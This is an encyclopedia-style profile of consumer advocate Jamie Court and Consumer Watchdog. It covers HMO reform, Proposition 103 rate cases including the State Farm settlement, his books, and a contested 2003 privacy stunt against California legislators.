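# Jamie Court, president of Consumer Watchdog: career, books and campaigns

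## From community organizer to the campaign for HMO patients' rights

Jamie Court is an American consumer advocate and the president of Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit that campaigns against insurers, banks, oil companies and technology companies. The activist Harvey Rosenfield founded the group in 1985. It was called the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights until at least early 2007, so older newspaper stories about Court use that name. In its official biography, *Jamie Court*, the group credits him with dozens of campaigns, three books and a part in starting the American patients' rights movement. Court became well known through that movement in the 1990s.

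Court graduated from Pomona College with a history degree in 1989, then went door to door raising money to enforce Proposition 103, the insurance measure that Rosenfield wrote and California voters passed in 1988. From 1990 to 1994 he worked on homelessness in Los Angeles, as an organizer for the interfaith lobbying group JERICHO and as associate director of Harbor Interfaith Shelter.

One episode from those years shows how Court would operate later. When Los Angeles County was considering cuts to public assistance, he bused in hundreds of homeless people from skid row and signed up every one of them to describe what the cuts would do. The law required officials to hear public comment, at two minutes a speaker, so even two hundred speakers would take more than six hours.

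Court joined Rosenfield's staff in 1994 to run its health care project, Consumers for Quality Care. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Local Forces Playing Key Roles in Patient Rights Issue*, a 2001 list of people in the debate, traces the project to a suggestion from consumer advocate Ralph Nader during the national debate over health coverage in 1993 and 1994. Court was still executive director in July 2003, when Peter Nicholas profiled him in the Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyist’s Guerrilla Tactics Get Attention*. Nicholas reported that the group had a staff of eight and a budget of $800,000, largely from foundations and private donors, and that Court visited the Capitol as little as he could. Court became president of the whole group later that year.

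### What HMOs refused, and why patients could seldom sue

A health maintenance organization (HMO) is a health insurer that controls costs by limiting which doctors and treatments it pays for. Many HMOs also paid doctors by capitation, a fixed sum per patient regardless of how much care the patient needed, so doctors earned more by providing less care. In *Making a Killing* (1999), Court and the policy consultant Francis Smith report that some primary care doctors received as little as $6 a month for each patient.

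The refusals that Court publicized mostly concerned expensive care for very sick people. Florence Corcoran, a Louisiana woman, had a high-risk pregnancy, and her doctor ordered her into the hospital. United Healthcare overruled the doctor and instead paid for ten hours a day of home nursing. The baby went into distress when no nurse was on duty, and died. Corcoran sued, but an appeals judge ruled against her, writing that the family had no remedy for what "may have been a serious mistake."

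Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a pension law, in 1974 to protect workers' benefits. The law overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux*, a 1987 case about a disability insurer, the Supreme Court ruled that ERISA barred a worker from suing in state court for damages over a mishandled claim. HMOs relied on the same ruling. In "Getting Away With Murder", the chapter on lawsuits in *Making a Killing*, Court and Smith describe what happens when a patient with coverage from a private employer sues an HMO in state court. The HMO moves the case to federal court, where a patient who wins can recover only the cost of the treatment the HMO should have covered. If the patient has died in the meantime, the HMO pays nothing. Court liked to compare this to a law under which a bank robber's only penalty is to return the money.

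By the book's count, 125 million Americans were in this position. People who bought their own insurance, worked for a government or a church, or had Medicare or Medicaid could still sue for damages. The HMO Health Net at first refused bone marrow transplants to three women with breast cancer, Nelene Fox, Christy deMeurers and Janice Bosworth. Fox and deMeurers had coverage through public employers, and both families won damages. In 1993 a California jury awarded almost $90 million, as Hoff told cancer doctors at the time in *BMT*. Bosworth had coverage through a private employer, Health Net itself, and her family could recover nothing.

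These cases are good evidence about the law but much weaker evidence that the HMO was wrong about the medicine. John Glaspy, the UCLA doctor who treated deMeurers, told Time's *MEDICAL CARE* that the transplant may have shortened her life. Randomized trials reported from 1999 onward found that women with advanced breast cancer lived no longer after such transplants than after standard chemotherapy. A refusal that looked like pure greed in 1993 now looks more defensible, at least for this treatment. But these findings hardly excuse an insurer whose policy, by Hoff's account, specifically covered bone marrow transplants.

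ERISA never protected a doctor who botched an operation, and in some cases it didn't protect the HMO that employed the doctor either. The Society of Actuaries (2001) described malpractice suits against managed care companies as difficult but not impossible. The Cato Institute (2000), which opposed the right-to-sue bills in Congress, went further and listed the HMOs' "special exemption" from lawsuits among the popular misunderstandings of ERISA. Court and Smith concede the point about malpractice, but their complaint is about cases in which the company doesn't treat the patient and only refuses to pay.

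Even patients whose claims ERISA didn't block often had to take them to private arbitration, because their enrollment forms required it. Wilfredo Engalla's doctors at Kaiser, California's big nonprofit HMO, mistook his lung cancer for colds and allergies for five years. His family then waited more than six months for a hearing. Kaiser's contract promised an arbitrator within 60 days, but its own statistician found that the company had met that deadline in 1 percent of cases, and that the average wait for a hearing in the late 1980s was 863 days. The California Supreme Court ruled six to one that patients could go to court if they could show such stalling.

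### Proposition 216

Court first tried to change the rules through a ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes to a statewide vote once its backers collect enough signatures from registered voters. California adopted the procedure in 1911. Backers file their text with the attorney general, who gives it an official title and summary. They then have six months to gather signatures, and an ordinary statute in the 2026 cycle needs 546,651. A measure that qualifies goes on the November ballot, where a simple majority makes it law. If two competing measures both pass, the one with more votes prevails.

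Most proposed ballot measures in California fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 filings since the process began. Nineteen percent of them reached the ballot, and voters approved 35 percent of those, or about one law for every fifteen filings.

A ballot initiative is an attractive gamble because an industry that loses at the polls can't simply have legislators rewrite the law. Under the state constitution, legislators can amend or repeal an initiative statute only with voters' approval, unless the initiative itself allows otherwise. Since about 2014, backers have also been able to withdraw a measure before the election in exchange for a bill they like, an option Court didn't have in 1996.

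That year he, Rosenfield and the California Nurses Association put Proposition 216 on the ballot. It would have stopped health plans from discouraging doctors and nurses from telling patients about treatments or pressing for those treatments. It also included staffing standards, a nonprofit association to represent patients, new taxes on health care companies that merged or restructured and, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, a right to sue.

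It won 38.7 percent of the vote. The taxes and a rival measure, Proposition 214, probably both hurt it. Proposition 214, from a health workers' union, offered much the same protections without the taxes and also failed. Health plans and business groups campaigned against both measures, arguing that they would raise premiums. Klaus and colleagues point out that Californians who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no. Having two long, nearly identical measures on one ballot gave voters more reason to be unsure.

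### The casualty of the day

Court had more success with cheaper tactics. He faxed lawmakers a "casualty of the day," with the face and story of a patient whom an HMO had allegedly harmed. He dumped a load of dried beans in front of a meeting of HMO executives to mock them as bean counters. At a legislative hearing in the mid-1990s, his group put a dead fish on the table to suggest that the reforms under discussion were a red herring.

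These stunts were silly but calculated. Rosenfield told Nicholas that in Sacramento "the people with the most money win," so a group without money has to draw its power from the public. Conventional lobbyists thought this was madness. Dan Dunmoyer, who represented insurers, told the Los Angeles Times that "today's opponent is tomorrow's ally," and lobbyists who threaten people lose potential allies. But Court was trying to get a complicated subject into the newspapers, and a named patient with a photograph does that better than a briefing on pension law. By 1999, when he was 32, he was ready to move on. In Modern Healthcare's *California Consumer Advocate Mounts Full-Court Press On Managed Care*, he said of the early years, "You had to throw bombs, because no one was paying attention."

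It is harder to say whether the stunts changed any votes. In 1997 and 1998, Court's side backed a modest bill for patients whose life or health was in danger. It would have barred an HMO from overruling the treating doctor unless another qualified doctor had examined the patient. The industry fought the bill, and Governor Pete Wilson vetoed it.

Gray Davis succeeded Wilson as governor in January 1999 and assigned a cabinet member to oversee an HMO reform package, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Michael J. Bidart*. Davis signed the reforms in September 1999. Some accounts of Court's career wrongly say he signed them in 1998, when Wilson was still governor.

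The laws gave patients several things they had not had before:

- An HMO now had a legal duty to take ordinary care in arranging medically necessary treatment. A patient who suffered substantial harm because the HMO denied, delayed or changed that treatment could sue for damages, in most cases after going through outside review.
- A patient whose HMO refused treatment as unnecessary or experimental could take the dispute to independent doctors, and their decision bound the HMO.
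- Patients gained a right to a second opinion.
- A new state department took over the regulation of HMOs.

The rights to sue and to outside review took effect in 2001. A separate 1999 law required minimum nurse staffing in hospitals, another idea from the losing initiative, but the initiative's proposed taxes were never revived.

Three years after voters rejected Proposition 216 by a wide margin, the legislature had passed much of it. Court deserves some of the credit, since he had spent five years keeping the subject in front of legislators. The new governor, Davis, probably mattered at least as much, given that Wilson had rejected a weaker bill a year earlier. But Court's group soon criticized Davis too. In 2000 it printed cards showing his face on a milk carton to suggest he was missing from the HMO debate.

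### *Making a Killing* and the argument over costs

Court and Smith finished their book in the summer of 1999, while the California bills were still pending. It opens with the case of David Goodrich, a deputy district attorney with stomach cancer. Aetna, then the country's largest managed care company, took four months to approve a transplant and high-dose chemotherapy, although the industry's standard for urgent requests was 24 to 48 hours. Goodrich died in 1995, worried about leaving his wife with $750,000 in medical bills. In January 1999 a jury ordered Aetna to pay her $120 million.

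*Making a Killing* argues from cases like this that for-profit companies took over community HMOs in the 1990s and moved medical decisions from doctors to administrators. Because ERISA removed the penalty for wrongly refusing care, the book argues, refusing care became profitable, and companies that behaved well lost business to those that didn't. The first remedy it proposes is the right to sue. The closing chapter, "The Battle to Make Health Care Work", adds a ban on compulsory arbitration, state approval of premium increases (which Proposition 103 already required of car and home insurers) and, more radically, an end to investor ownership of HMOs.

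In a short review, *Making a Killing*, Ramares says the authors interviewed more than 1,000 patients. These case histories can't show how often HMOs wrongly refused care, because nobody interviewed the patients who had no complaint. The best evidence in the book is an Aetna training video that came out in an Alaska lawsuit in 1998, in which company lawyers teach claims staff to distinguish between customers who can sue for damages and customers who can't. One lawyer explains that "you really may have to do more" for the first group. An employee of twenty years recalls that the department used to investigate practically every case and now investigates very few, with 800 or 900 files per person compared with about 200 at competitors. The video is close to direct proof that the threat of a lawsuit changed how the company behaved. Its one real weakness is that it concerned disability claims.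 Aetna first said that its health insurance policies were no different, and later said that people had misinterpreted the tape.

The Los Angeles Times' *Media Mix Column Book Review* from February 2000, headlined "HMO Story Is Thorough but Dated," called the book "one of the most descriptive records" of HMO medicine in the 1990s and its case compelling. Most of the stories came from the middle of the decade, and the reviewer wanted more on recent HMOs and on why reform kept failing. The criticism is fair, though reform succeeded in California in the same months that the book appeared.

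Health plans answered that lawsuits cost money and do not improve medicine. Susan Pisano of the American Association of Health Plans, the industry's trade group, made this argument to Court on NPR's *JAMIE COURT AND SUSAN PISANO DISCUSS PATIENTS’ BILL OF RIGHTS*, as the Senate debated a federal bill. She argued that doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests, which raises premiums and leaves more people uninsured. She said that managed care had kept the number of uninsured people lower than it would have been otherwise. Instead of lawsuits, she proposed a fast outside review by doctors that would be binding on the plan.

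Court and Smith had numbers for the first part of this:

| Source | What it estimated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Family Foundation, 1998 | Lawsuits and settlements among a million California public employees who could already sue | At most 13 cents per member per month |
| Milliman & Robertson, actuaries for a Texas HMO | Effect of Texas's 1997 law making HMOs liable | 34 cents per member per month, about 0.3 percent |
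| Congressional Budget Office, 1998 | A national right to sue, including unnecessary tests | 1.2 percent of premiums |

The estimates differ more than they appear to. At the premium that the Texas figures imply, about $113 a month, the budget office's 1.2 percent comes to $1.36, about ten times the Kaiser figure. Much of the gap must come from the defensive medicine that worried Pisano, which the budget office counted and Kaiser did not. So she was right that liability adds costs beyond those of the lawsuits themselves. The total was still small, and nearly eight in ten Americans in a 1998 poll said they would accept an extra $1 to $10 a month for the right to sue. The authors call the Texas experience their greatest evidence, but it proves less than they want it to. Nobody had sued in the first nine months, which is a short time for a liability law.

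Pisano had the stronger argument on outside review in one respect, because a patient who needs treatment within ten days needs a decision, and damages arrive years later. Court and Smith replied that review without the threat of a lawsuit is a sham, and they could cite California's own record. A 1996 law gave patients outside review when they were refused experimental treatment, but for six months the state had no accredited reviewers, and then it had only two. One of them advertised to HMOs that it rejected between a third and a half of the cases it saw. The package that Davis signed combined review with liability, as Court and Smith had recommended.

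Congress never enacted a comparable law. The Los Angeles Business Journal reports Court's view that Proposition 216 helped launch the federal legislation of 1997 and 1998, which is possible but hard to check. In 2001 the Senate passed a patients' bill of rights in June and the House passed a weaker version in August, but the two chambers never agreed on a common text.

That left ERISA as it was. In a report on the ERISA loophole, Court had called it "a cruel hoax" to pass state protections that most patients could not use, as California Healthline's *ERISA* records. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed states to require outside review when an employer buys coverage from an HMO. In 2004, in *Aetna Health v. Davila*, it held that ERISA overrides the Texas liability law, the model that Court and Smith had urged on every other state. Patients who sue over a refusal can therefore recover only the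 payment that the HMO wrongly denied, as *Health Law* (2011) explains. California's liability law rests on a similar duty of care, so it now mainly helps people whose coverage falls outside ERISA, such as government workers. Most Californians with insurance from a private employer were left with outside review, the remedy the industry had preferred.

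## Proposition 103 and the group's method of ballot measures and legal challenges

The group's most important law, Rosenfield's Proposition 103, predates Court. Unlike the HMO laws of 1999, which the legislature passed, it was a ballot measure. Voters approved it in November 1988 with 51.13 percent of the vote, a margin of about 214,000 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 103 (1988)*. Court started out raising money to enforce the measure and now leads its defense.

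Rosenfield's campaign spent $2.9 million. The insurance industry spent about $63 million and put three competing measures on the same ballot in the hope of confusing voters, but all three failed. Rosenfield had Ralph Nader's endorsement and door-to-door canvassers, and he was good at getting on television. He brought guards along when he delivered the petitions, and his campaign tried to unload truckloads of cow manure at the headquarters of Farmers Insurance. Court later used dried beans in a similar publicity stunt.

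### What the law changed

Before 1988, insurers didn't have to file their rates with the state, according to *Proposition 103* (2023), a California Senate fact sheet for legislators. Proposition 103 covers car, home and most other property and liability insurance, and it made four main changes.

The most popular provision was the rollback. It required insurers to cut their rates to at least 20 percent below November 1987 levels, and for a year they could raise them only if they faced insolvency. Insurers sued two days after the election. In May 1989 the California Supreme Court, in *Calfarm Ins. Co. v. Deukmejian*, unanimously upheld the rollback but ruled that each company was entitled to a fair rate of return. The insurance commissioner therefore had to work out refunds company by company. Insurers eventually paid back $1.3 billion, according to written answers that the actuary J. Robert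 Hunter appears to have given the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The other changes were permanent. Insurers now need the state's approval before they use a new rate, and the commissioner may not approve one that is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Car insurers must base premiums first on a driver's safety record, then on annual mileage, then on years of experience. They need the commissioner's permission to use any other factor. Good drivers get a discount of at least 20 percent. Voters now elect the insurance commissioner.

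Two lesser-known clauses of Proposition 103 explain much of what Consumer Watchdog does. The first, quoted in the group's *Text of Proposition 103*, lets the legislature amend the law only by a two-thirds vote and only to "further its purposes." The group can therefore ask a court to strike down an amendment that weakens the law. According to the Senate fact sheet, it routinely sues and often wins. The second clause lets any person intervene in a rate case and collect fees for useful work. Rosenfield had also wanted a separate nonprofit, with elected leaders, to represent policyholders, but the court struck out that provision, leaving the job to any groups that chose to do it.

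### How a rate challenge works

1. The insurer files an application and has to prove that the new rate is justified. The public can inspect everything in the file.
2. The commissioner announces the application. If nobody acts, the rate wins approval automatically 60 days later.
3. An outside party, the intervenor, has 45 days from the announcement to ask for a hearing.
4. If there is a hearing, an administrative law judge takes evidence. The intervenor can demand documents from the insurer and bring its own actuary. The parties can also settle.
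5. The judge proposes a decision, and the commissioner adopts, changes or rejects it.
6. The intervenor claims its fees. It has to show that it represented consumers and made a "substantial contribution" to the outcome. In a rate case the insurer pays.

The 7 percent threshold applies at the third step. When an insurer requests an increase of 7 percent or less on personal insurance, the commissioner can deny a hearing request by giving written reasons. Above 7 percent (15 percent for commercial insurance), the commissioner must hold a hearing if someone requests one in time. The threshold is not a cap on increases, though people often describe it as one. An insurer can request 30 percent, and if no one asks for a hearing, the law doesn't require one. Insurers do have a reason to request an increase just under the threshold, such as 6.9 percent, because the commissioner can then deny a hearing.

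An application is also approved by default after 180 days. Hearings and lawsuits stop the count, and insurers can waive the limit.

### The State Farm case

State Farm General, State Farm's California home insurance arm, applied for large rate increases in June and July 2024, saying it needed them to stay solvent. Consumer Watchdog filed three petitions to intervene, two of them on the last permitted day. In September, State Farm waived its deadlines.

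In January 2025, the Palisades and Eaton fires burned through parts of Los Angeles. On February 3, State Farm asked for an emergency rate increase that would take effect immediately, with refunds if a full hearing later found it excessive. *California's Approval of Interim Rate Relief for State Farm* (Baysinger, Duchene and colleagues, 2025), written afterwards for insurers, notes that no insurer had ever before won this kind of interim relief in a Proposition 103 rate case.

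The insurance department and State Farm agreed on a reduced emergency increase, which Consumer Watchdog opposed mostly because of its timing. In *Commissioner Lara Approves Unjustified $749 Million State Farm Home Insurance Rate Hike*, the group complained that customers had to pay now while State Farm could wait months "before having to show its math." This is a reasonable reading of a law that puts the burden of proof on the insurer. But a company that really is close to insolvency can't wait for a two-year case to finish, and the promise of refunds met part of the objection.

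After a three-day hearing in April, the judge sided with State Farm and the department. Commissioner Ricardo Lara adopted the ruling on May 13, on condition that State Farm's parent company put in $400 million. The case then went on for another ten months before all three parties settled. Their terms are in the California Department of Insurance's *Stipulation and Request for Proposed Decision and Order re Rate Application* (2026):

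| Policy | Requested in 2024 | Emergency request, February 2025 | Emergency rate, June 2025 | Final rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 30% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Renters | 52% | 15% | 15% | 15.65% |
| Condominium owners | 36% | 15% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Rental dwellings | 38% | 38% | 38% | 32.8% |

Condominium owners and landlords got refunds with 10 percent interest. State Farm also agreed not to start any new mass non-renewals of homeowners' policies in 2026 and to file for new rates by June 2027. Lara signed the final order on July 23, 2026, about two years after the first application.

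Consumer Watchdog puts the settlement's benefit to California consumers at about $530 million (*State Farm Settlement Saving California Consumers Approximately $530 Million Receives Final Approval*). Of this, $492 million is the difference between the final rates and the ones State Farm first requested. Gabriel Sanchez, a spokesman for the insurance department, declined to vouch for the total, saying the department didn't know how the group had calculated it (InsuranceNewsNet, *State Farm rate hike stands at 17% for California homeowners*).

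The estimate is right only if State Farm would otherwise have received everything it asked for. That is unlikely, because the department has its own actuaries and had already bargained the emergency homeowners' rate down to 17 percent, which also became the final rate. Consumer Watchdog had opposed that deal. The group has a better claim to credit for the condominium and rental rates, which fell below the emergency rates after months of litigation in which it took part, though it shares that credit with the department.

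### Proposition 17 and the ballot as a defense

Mercury Insurance has fought Proposition 103 harder than any other insurer. The law forbids car insurers from penalizing a driver solely for lacking previous coverage. Mercury wanted to offer discounts to people who had been continuously insured, including those switching from another company, and the legislature passed a bill to allow this in 2003. Consumer Watchdog sued, and an appeals court struck the bill down in 2005 because it didn't further the initiative's purposes.

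Mercury then turned to the voters, spending $16 million on Proposition 17, which went on the ballot in June 2010. It argued that loyal customers deserve a discount and should be able to take it with them when they switch insurers. Court's side answered that a discount for some drivers means a surcharge for the rest, as much as $1,000 for someone who had let a policy lapse. To mock Mercury's chief executive for refusing to debate, the group sent someone dressed as a chicken to hearings in the legislature. Mercury's side outspent the group twelve to one but narrowly lost. Mercury's chairman, George Joseph, paid for a similar measure in 2012, which voters also rejected.

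The group has done much better at defeating measures than at passing them. After Proposition 216, it lost a 1998 initiative against parts of electricity deregulation, and Court campaigned for a 2006 oil tax that won only 45.3 percent of the vote. In 2014 voters rejected Proposition 45, which would have extended prior approval to health insurance. The group's successes include the defeats of Proposition 17 and the four measures that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger backed in 2005, although public employee unions did most of the campaigning that year. Some of this pattern is due to voters' habit of voting no when unsure, which favors a measure's opponents regardless of their skill.

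### *Raising Hell* and the refinery law

Court turned this experience into a manual, *The Progressive's Guide to Raising Hell*, which came out three months after the Proposition 17 vote. He wrote it for progressives who had voted for change in 2008 and felt they hadn't gotten it. Court advises readers to expose what an opponent is doing, confront them in public, and keep up the pressure once they blunder. If legislators still won't act, he says, activists should write the law themselves and take it to the ballot. Mercury's refusal to debate is a good example of a blunder the group could use.

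The method can also backfire. In 2011, during a fight over health insurance rates, the group ran a television advertisement against state senator Ed Hernandez, and critics mocked the group's "Keystone Kops" tactics.

The biggest law to come out of Court's later campaigns regulated gasoline refiners. California gasoline prices rose far above the national average in 2022, and Court argued that refiners were profiteering. In March 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that required refiners to report much more about their costs and profits and created a state office to watch the market. It also let the California Energy Commission cap refiners' margins and fine companies that exceeded the cap.

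The commission never set a cap. Phillips 66 and Valero announced that they would close California refineries, and officials began to worry more about shortages than about profits. In August 2025 the commission put the penalty off for five years. The closures took away the political support for using the law, but they don't prove that it drove refiners out, because demand for gasoline was falling anyway. So far, Court's campaign has achieved the reporting rules and the market office.

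### Did Proposition 103 save drivers money?

The Consumer Federation of America estimated in 2008 that the law had saved California drivers more than $62 billion. California's car premiums rose much more slowly after 1989 than the national average, and Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner who wrote the study, counted the gap as savings. A later version of the claim put the total at $154 billion for 1989 to 2015.

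In a 2023 study for the International Center for Law & Economics, Lawrence Powell reached the opposite conclusion, that Californians would have saved nearly $25 billion over the same years without Proposition 103. Powell made different assumptions about what would have happened in California if the measure had failed. The two estimates are about $179 billion apart, so the result depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

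The federation's version has a serious problem, because premiums depend on claims, and claims in California may have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to rate regulation. One possible reason is a state supreme court ruling in August 1988, three months before the vote, that stopped accident victims from suing the other driver's insurer for handling a claim in bad faith. If such changes mattered, an estimate that credits Proposition 103 with the whole gap is too high. This doesn't show that the law cost drivers money. That is a much stronger claim, and it requires its own assumptions about how an unregulated market would have behaved.

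The federation is an association of consumer groups, funded by dues and grants, that favors strict regulation. The center receives money from companies and foundations and generally favors free markets. The $1.3 billion in refunds is the only one of these figures that doesn't depend on an estimate of what would have happened in California without Proposition 103.

### The insurance shortage

The dispute about home insurance is more urgent. State Farm stopped selling new homeowners' policies in California in 2023, and in March 2024 it announced it would drop about 72,000 property policies, according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog republished. Critics blame Proposition 103, arguing that insurers stopped selling because slow approvals kept rates below the real cost of wildfire risk. A 2024 *Orange County Register* column called for repealing the law, saying it had made the state's insurance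 problems worse.

The State Farm case gives them some support. Two years is a long time to settle a price, even allowing for the deadlines the company waived. But some of the restrictions insurers hated most were in the department's regulations, not the initiative. Lara could change those without a public vote, and in December 2024 he allowed insurers to use computer models of future catastrophes and to count the cost of reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). Insurers have also pulled back from Florida and Louisiana, which have no Proposition 103.

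In return for the new rules, insurers promised to cover more homes in fire-prone areas. Carmen Balber, Consumer Watchdog's executive director, says the public got a bad deal. Ten companies had sought $571 million in increases under the model rules and added only 12,000 policies, or $47,000 per policy, according to Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*. The per-policy figure is a poor measure because the increases also pay for the risk of homes that the companies already insure. The small number of new policies is a better argument, though that number may grow. CalMatters' *Insurers say they’re starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026) reported in September that companies were selling again, and State Farm has filed plans to insure homes whose owners have protected them against fire, according to Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif.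 Return For Fire-Hardened Homes*.

Proposition 103 probably made the insurance shortage worse by slowing rate increases that insurers needed after heavy fire losses, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

### New rules for intervenors

Lara also sought to restrict the intervenor system. He announced new rules in September 2025 but, by the group's account, had to withdraw and redo them in June 2026. The final version took effect on August 11. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of New Regulation Effective August 11, 2026* (2026), the department will cut intervenors' fees for work that was duplicative, excessive or not reasonably necessary. Intervenors can't raise issues outside their original petition without good cause. A nonprofit that wants fees must submit its latest tax filing, disclose conflicts of interest from the past two years and provide evidence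 of how it learns consumers' views.

The last requirement is awkward for a group without a large voting membership, but there is some reason for it, because intervenors are paid under the law to represent consumers.

A second, more important rule in October lets insurers ask the department for a review before they formally apply, and the department publishes its initial view of the right rate. Balber objected in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (2026) that such rules would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings. Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026) reported that the regulation keeps the intervenor process. Groups can still object, but by the time they can do so, the insurer and the department may already agree on a rate, and it will be harder for a group to prove it made a substantial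 contribution.

These rules may not last. Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* that Jane Kim, a consumer advocate elected in November 2026 to succeed Lara, plans to review his changes.

### The group's money and Court's pay

Critics have long said that Consumer Watchdog profits from the law its founder wrote. Insurers pay the fees but can be expected to recover the cost from customers, as Lara argued when defending the new rules. "Every dollar in the rate review process belongs to consumers," he wrote in his *Response to letter opposing transparency and accountability reforms* (2026). The group replies that its work saves policyholders far more than it costs them. It collects nothing unless the commissioner or a court finds that it contributed to the result. That is a real check, but the fee system still rewards the group for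 taking part in cases and gives it a financial reason to oppose any simpler system.

In December 2017, John Myers reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that documents showed a close financial relationship between Consumer Watchdog and several political consultants. He also reported that the group didn't disclose its contributors, which raised questions about some of its actions. Charities may lawfully keep their donors' names private, and many do. But a group that demands disclosure from others, and whose slogan is "Expose. Confront. Change.", should expect people to ask who pays for its campaigns.

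Politico reported a harsher version of the complaint in October 2023, noting that critics had called Court a "complainer for hire." The article was otherwise fairly favorable. Its headline said his tactics were finally working, and the article credited him with significant policy wins under Newsom. Secrecy about donors makes the charge hard to prove or dismiss.

In 2019 the group took in $4.79 million, spent $3.51 million and had net assets of $5.31 million, according to a tax filing quoted by InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site. Its spending had more than quadrupled since 2003. Court's compensation in the 2022 filing was more than $400,000, over a tenth of what the group spent in 2019. This is a lot for a nonprofit of that size, even in Los Angeles, and opponents can easily use it against him because he campaigns against corporate excess.

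## Privacy campaigns against banks and Google

Court's second book, *Corporateering*, came out in 2003, while the California legislature was debating what banks could do with their customers' data. According to Open Library's catalogue entry, Court opens the book by asking whether companies that trade in private medical and financial information without permission have "changed ethical custom." His group raised much the same question with the banks that year and later with Google.

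### The argument of *Corporateering*

Court coined the word "corporateering". In a Publishers Weekly interview, also titled *Corporateering*, he told Norman Oder that he was thinking of words like electioneering and profiteering. In short, it means putting commerce ahead of culture. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Interview with Jamie Court, Executive Director with FTCR* (2003), he counted social customs, ethics and the rule of law as culture. A company that makes customers give up a jury trial to rent a car is therefore corporateering, while one that only charges too much is not. The San Francisco Bay Guardian's *Corporateering Book Review* lists freedoms that companies take, including privacy, the right to organize, a free press, access to the courts, honest elections and public space without advertising.

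An opt-out privacy rule lets a company share a person's data until that person objects, while an opt-in rule requires the person's agreement first. In a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Everything Has a Price, Including Your Private Information*, Court complained that companies had in effect enrolled everyone in data sharing and left individuals to write letters asking to get out. The companies said that sharing helped them work out which products a customer needed, and testified that an opt-in rule might violate the First Amendment. Court answered that the California constitution makes privacy an inalienable right, and that individuals and society have to deal with the resulting identity theft.

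The book traces the problem to a 1971 memo in which Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards joined the Supreme Court, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to change public attitudes to business. As the Associated Press' *Book warns about the dangers of 'corporateering'* summarizes the argument, corporate money then paid for a wave of think tanks, lobbying groups and academic programs. That account is fair, but Court was wrong to tell Oder that until the past thirty years corporations "served only a commercial purpose." California adopted the ballot initiative in 1911 largely because of the Southern Pacific Railroad's power over the state's politics.

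Some of Court's remedies are small. Readers can mail back empty business-reply envelopes so that the junk mailer pays the postage, claim $500 from a telemarketer who ignores a do-not-call request, or cross out the arbitration clause before signing a contract, which Court does himself with mixed results. Others are drastic, such as the "three strikes" bill his group was backing. It would require a corporation to advertise its first felony conviction in newspapers, pay a large fine for the second and lose the right to do business in California after the third. Court admitted that the group had found only one company over the limit, Teledyne, and said the bill was meant as a deterrent.

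Reviewers mostly accepted the book's diagnosis. The Los Angeles Times' *How the corporate big picture affects the little guy* called it astute about how corporations had turned people against unions and government. USA Today's *Fighting Corporate America* added that corporations were powerful partly because they had made life so much more comfortable, a point Court concedes.

Reviewers' doubts were about Court's remedies. Publishers Weekly, in its review *Corporateering*, found his arguments compelling but said he "doesn't offer much in the way of prescriptive solutions." (According to *Critical Reviews*, a promotional page for the book, the magazine thought his proposals practical.) In a review also called *Corporateering*, Mokhiber and Robert Weissman, who call Court a friend, described his list of reforms as useful but not novel. They preferred his point that when government doesn't regulate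 companies, companies are free to regulate people, for example through form contracts.

An interviewer at Corporate Crime Reporter objected that people can turn off the television and refuse the credit card. Court replied that they could if they realized how big the problem was. His answer is weak for television but convincing for bank data, because people can't opt out of a practice they have never heard of.

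### The stalled bill

A 1999 federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, let financial companies share customers' data freely with affiliates (companies under the same ownership), and with outside companies unless the customer opted out. The act let states set stricter rules, and state senator Jackie Speier spent years trying to make California's the strictest. Banks and insurers defeated every attempt. In 2002 her bill fell three votes short of the 41 it needed in the Assembly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial Privacy Bill Signed*.

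After that defeat, Chris Larsen, chief executive of the online lender E-Loan, promised to take the question to voters. He had already put $1 million into the effort, CU Times reported in *Financial Privacy Law Killed in California, Supporters Vow to Try Again* (2002). Larsen also had a business interest, since he believed privacy worries kept people from using online services.

Speier's next bill, SB 1, passed the Senate in March 2003 and reached the Assembly's banking committee in June. Consumer Watchdog had opposed the bill and withdrew its opposition only in response to proposed amendments that would clearly require written consent. Three of the committee's twelve members voted yes, and the bill stalled again.

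### The Social Security numbers

Court's group responded by buying legislators' Social Security numbers online for $26. It posted the first four digits for eight committee members who had opposed the bill or not voted. Governor Davis had said that personal information shouldn't be traded like baseball cards, so the group also made a baseball card of him showing the first three digits of his number. In Consumer Watchdog's announcement, *No Financial Privacy For Californians, None For Politicians Who Stop Bill*, Court warned that politicians who wouldn't shield the public's data "have no privacy until new laws are passed."

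The legislators were furious, including those on his side. In the Santa Rosa Press-Democrat's *Privacy advocates strike back at lawmakers*, Patricia Wiggins, who chaired the committee and had voted for the bill, accused him of extortion and predicted that the stunt would hurt the cause. Speier wrote to him that it was ironic to violate people's privacy in the name of protecting it, adding, "I neither need nor want help like this," the Los Angeles Times reported. The Assembly speaker asked the California Highway Patrol to investigate, because the state constitution makes it a felony to influence a legislator's vote through intimidation. There is no sign that charges followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* cited the episode as an example of increasingly extreme lobbying.

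Court defended the group by saying the legislators had cared about privacy only once it was their own. He also said the group posted the numbers after the vote and made no direct calls to sway anyone.

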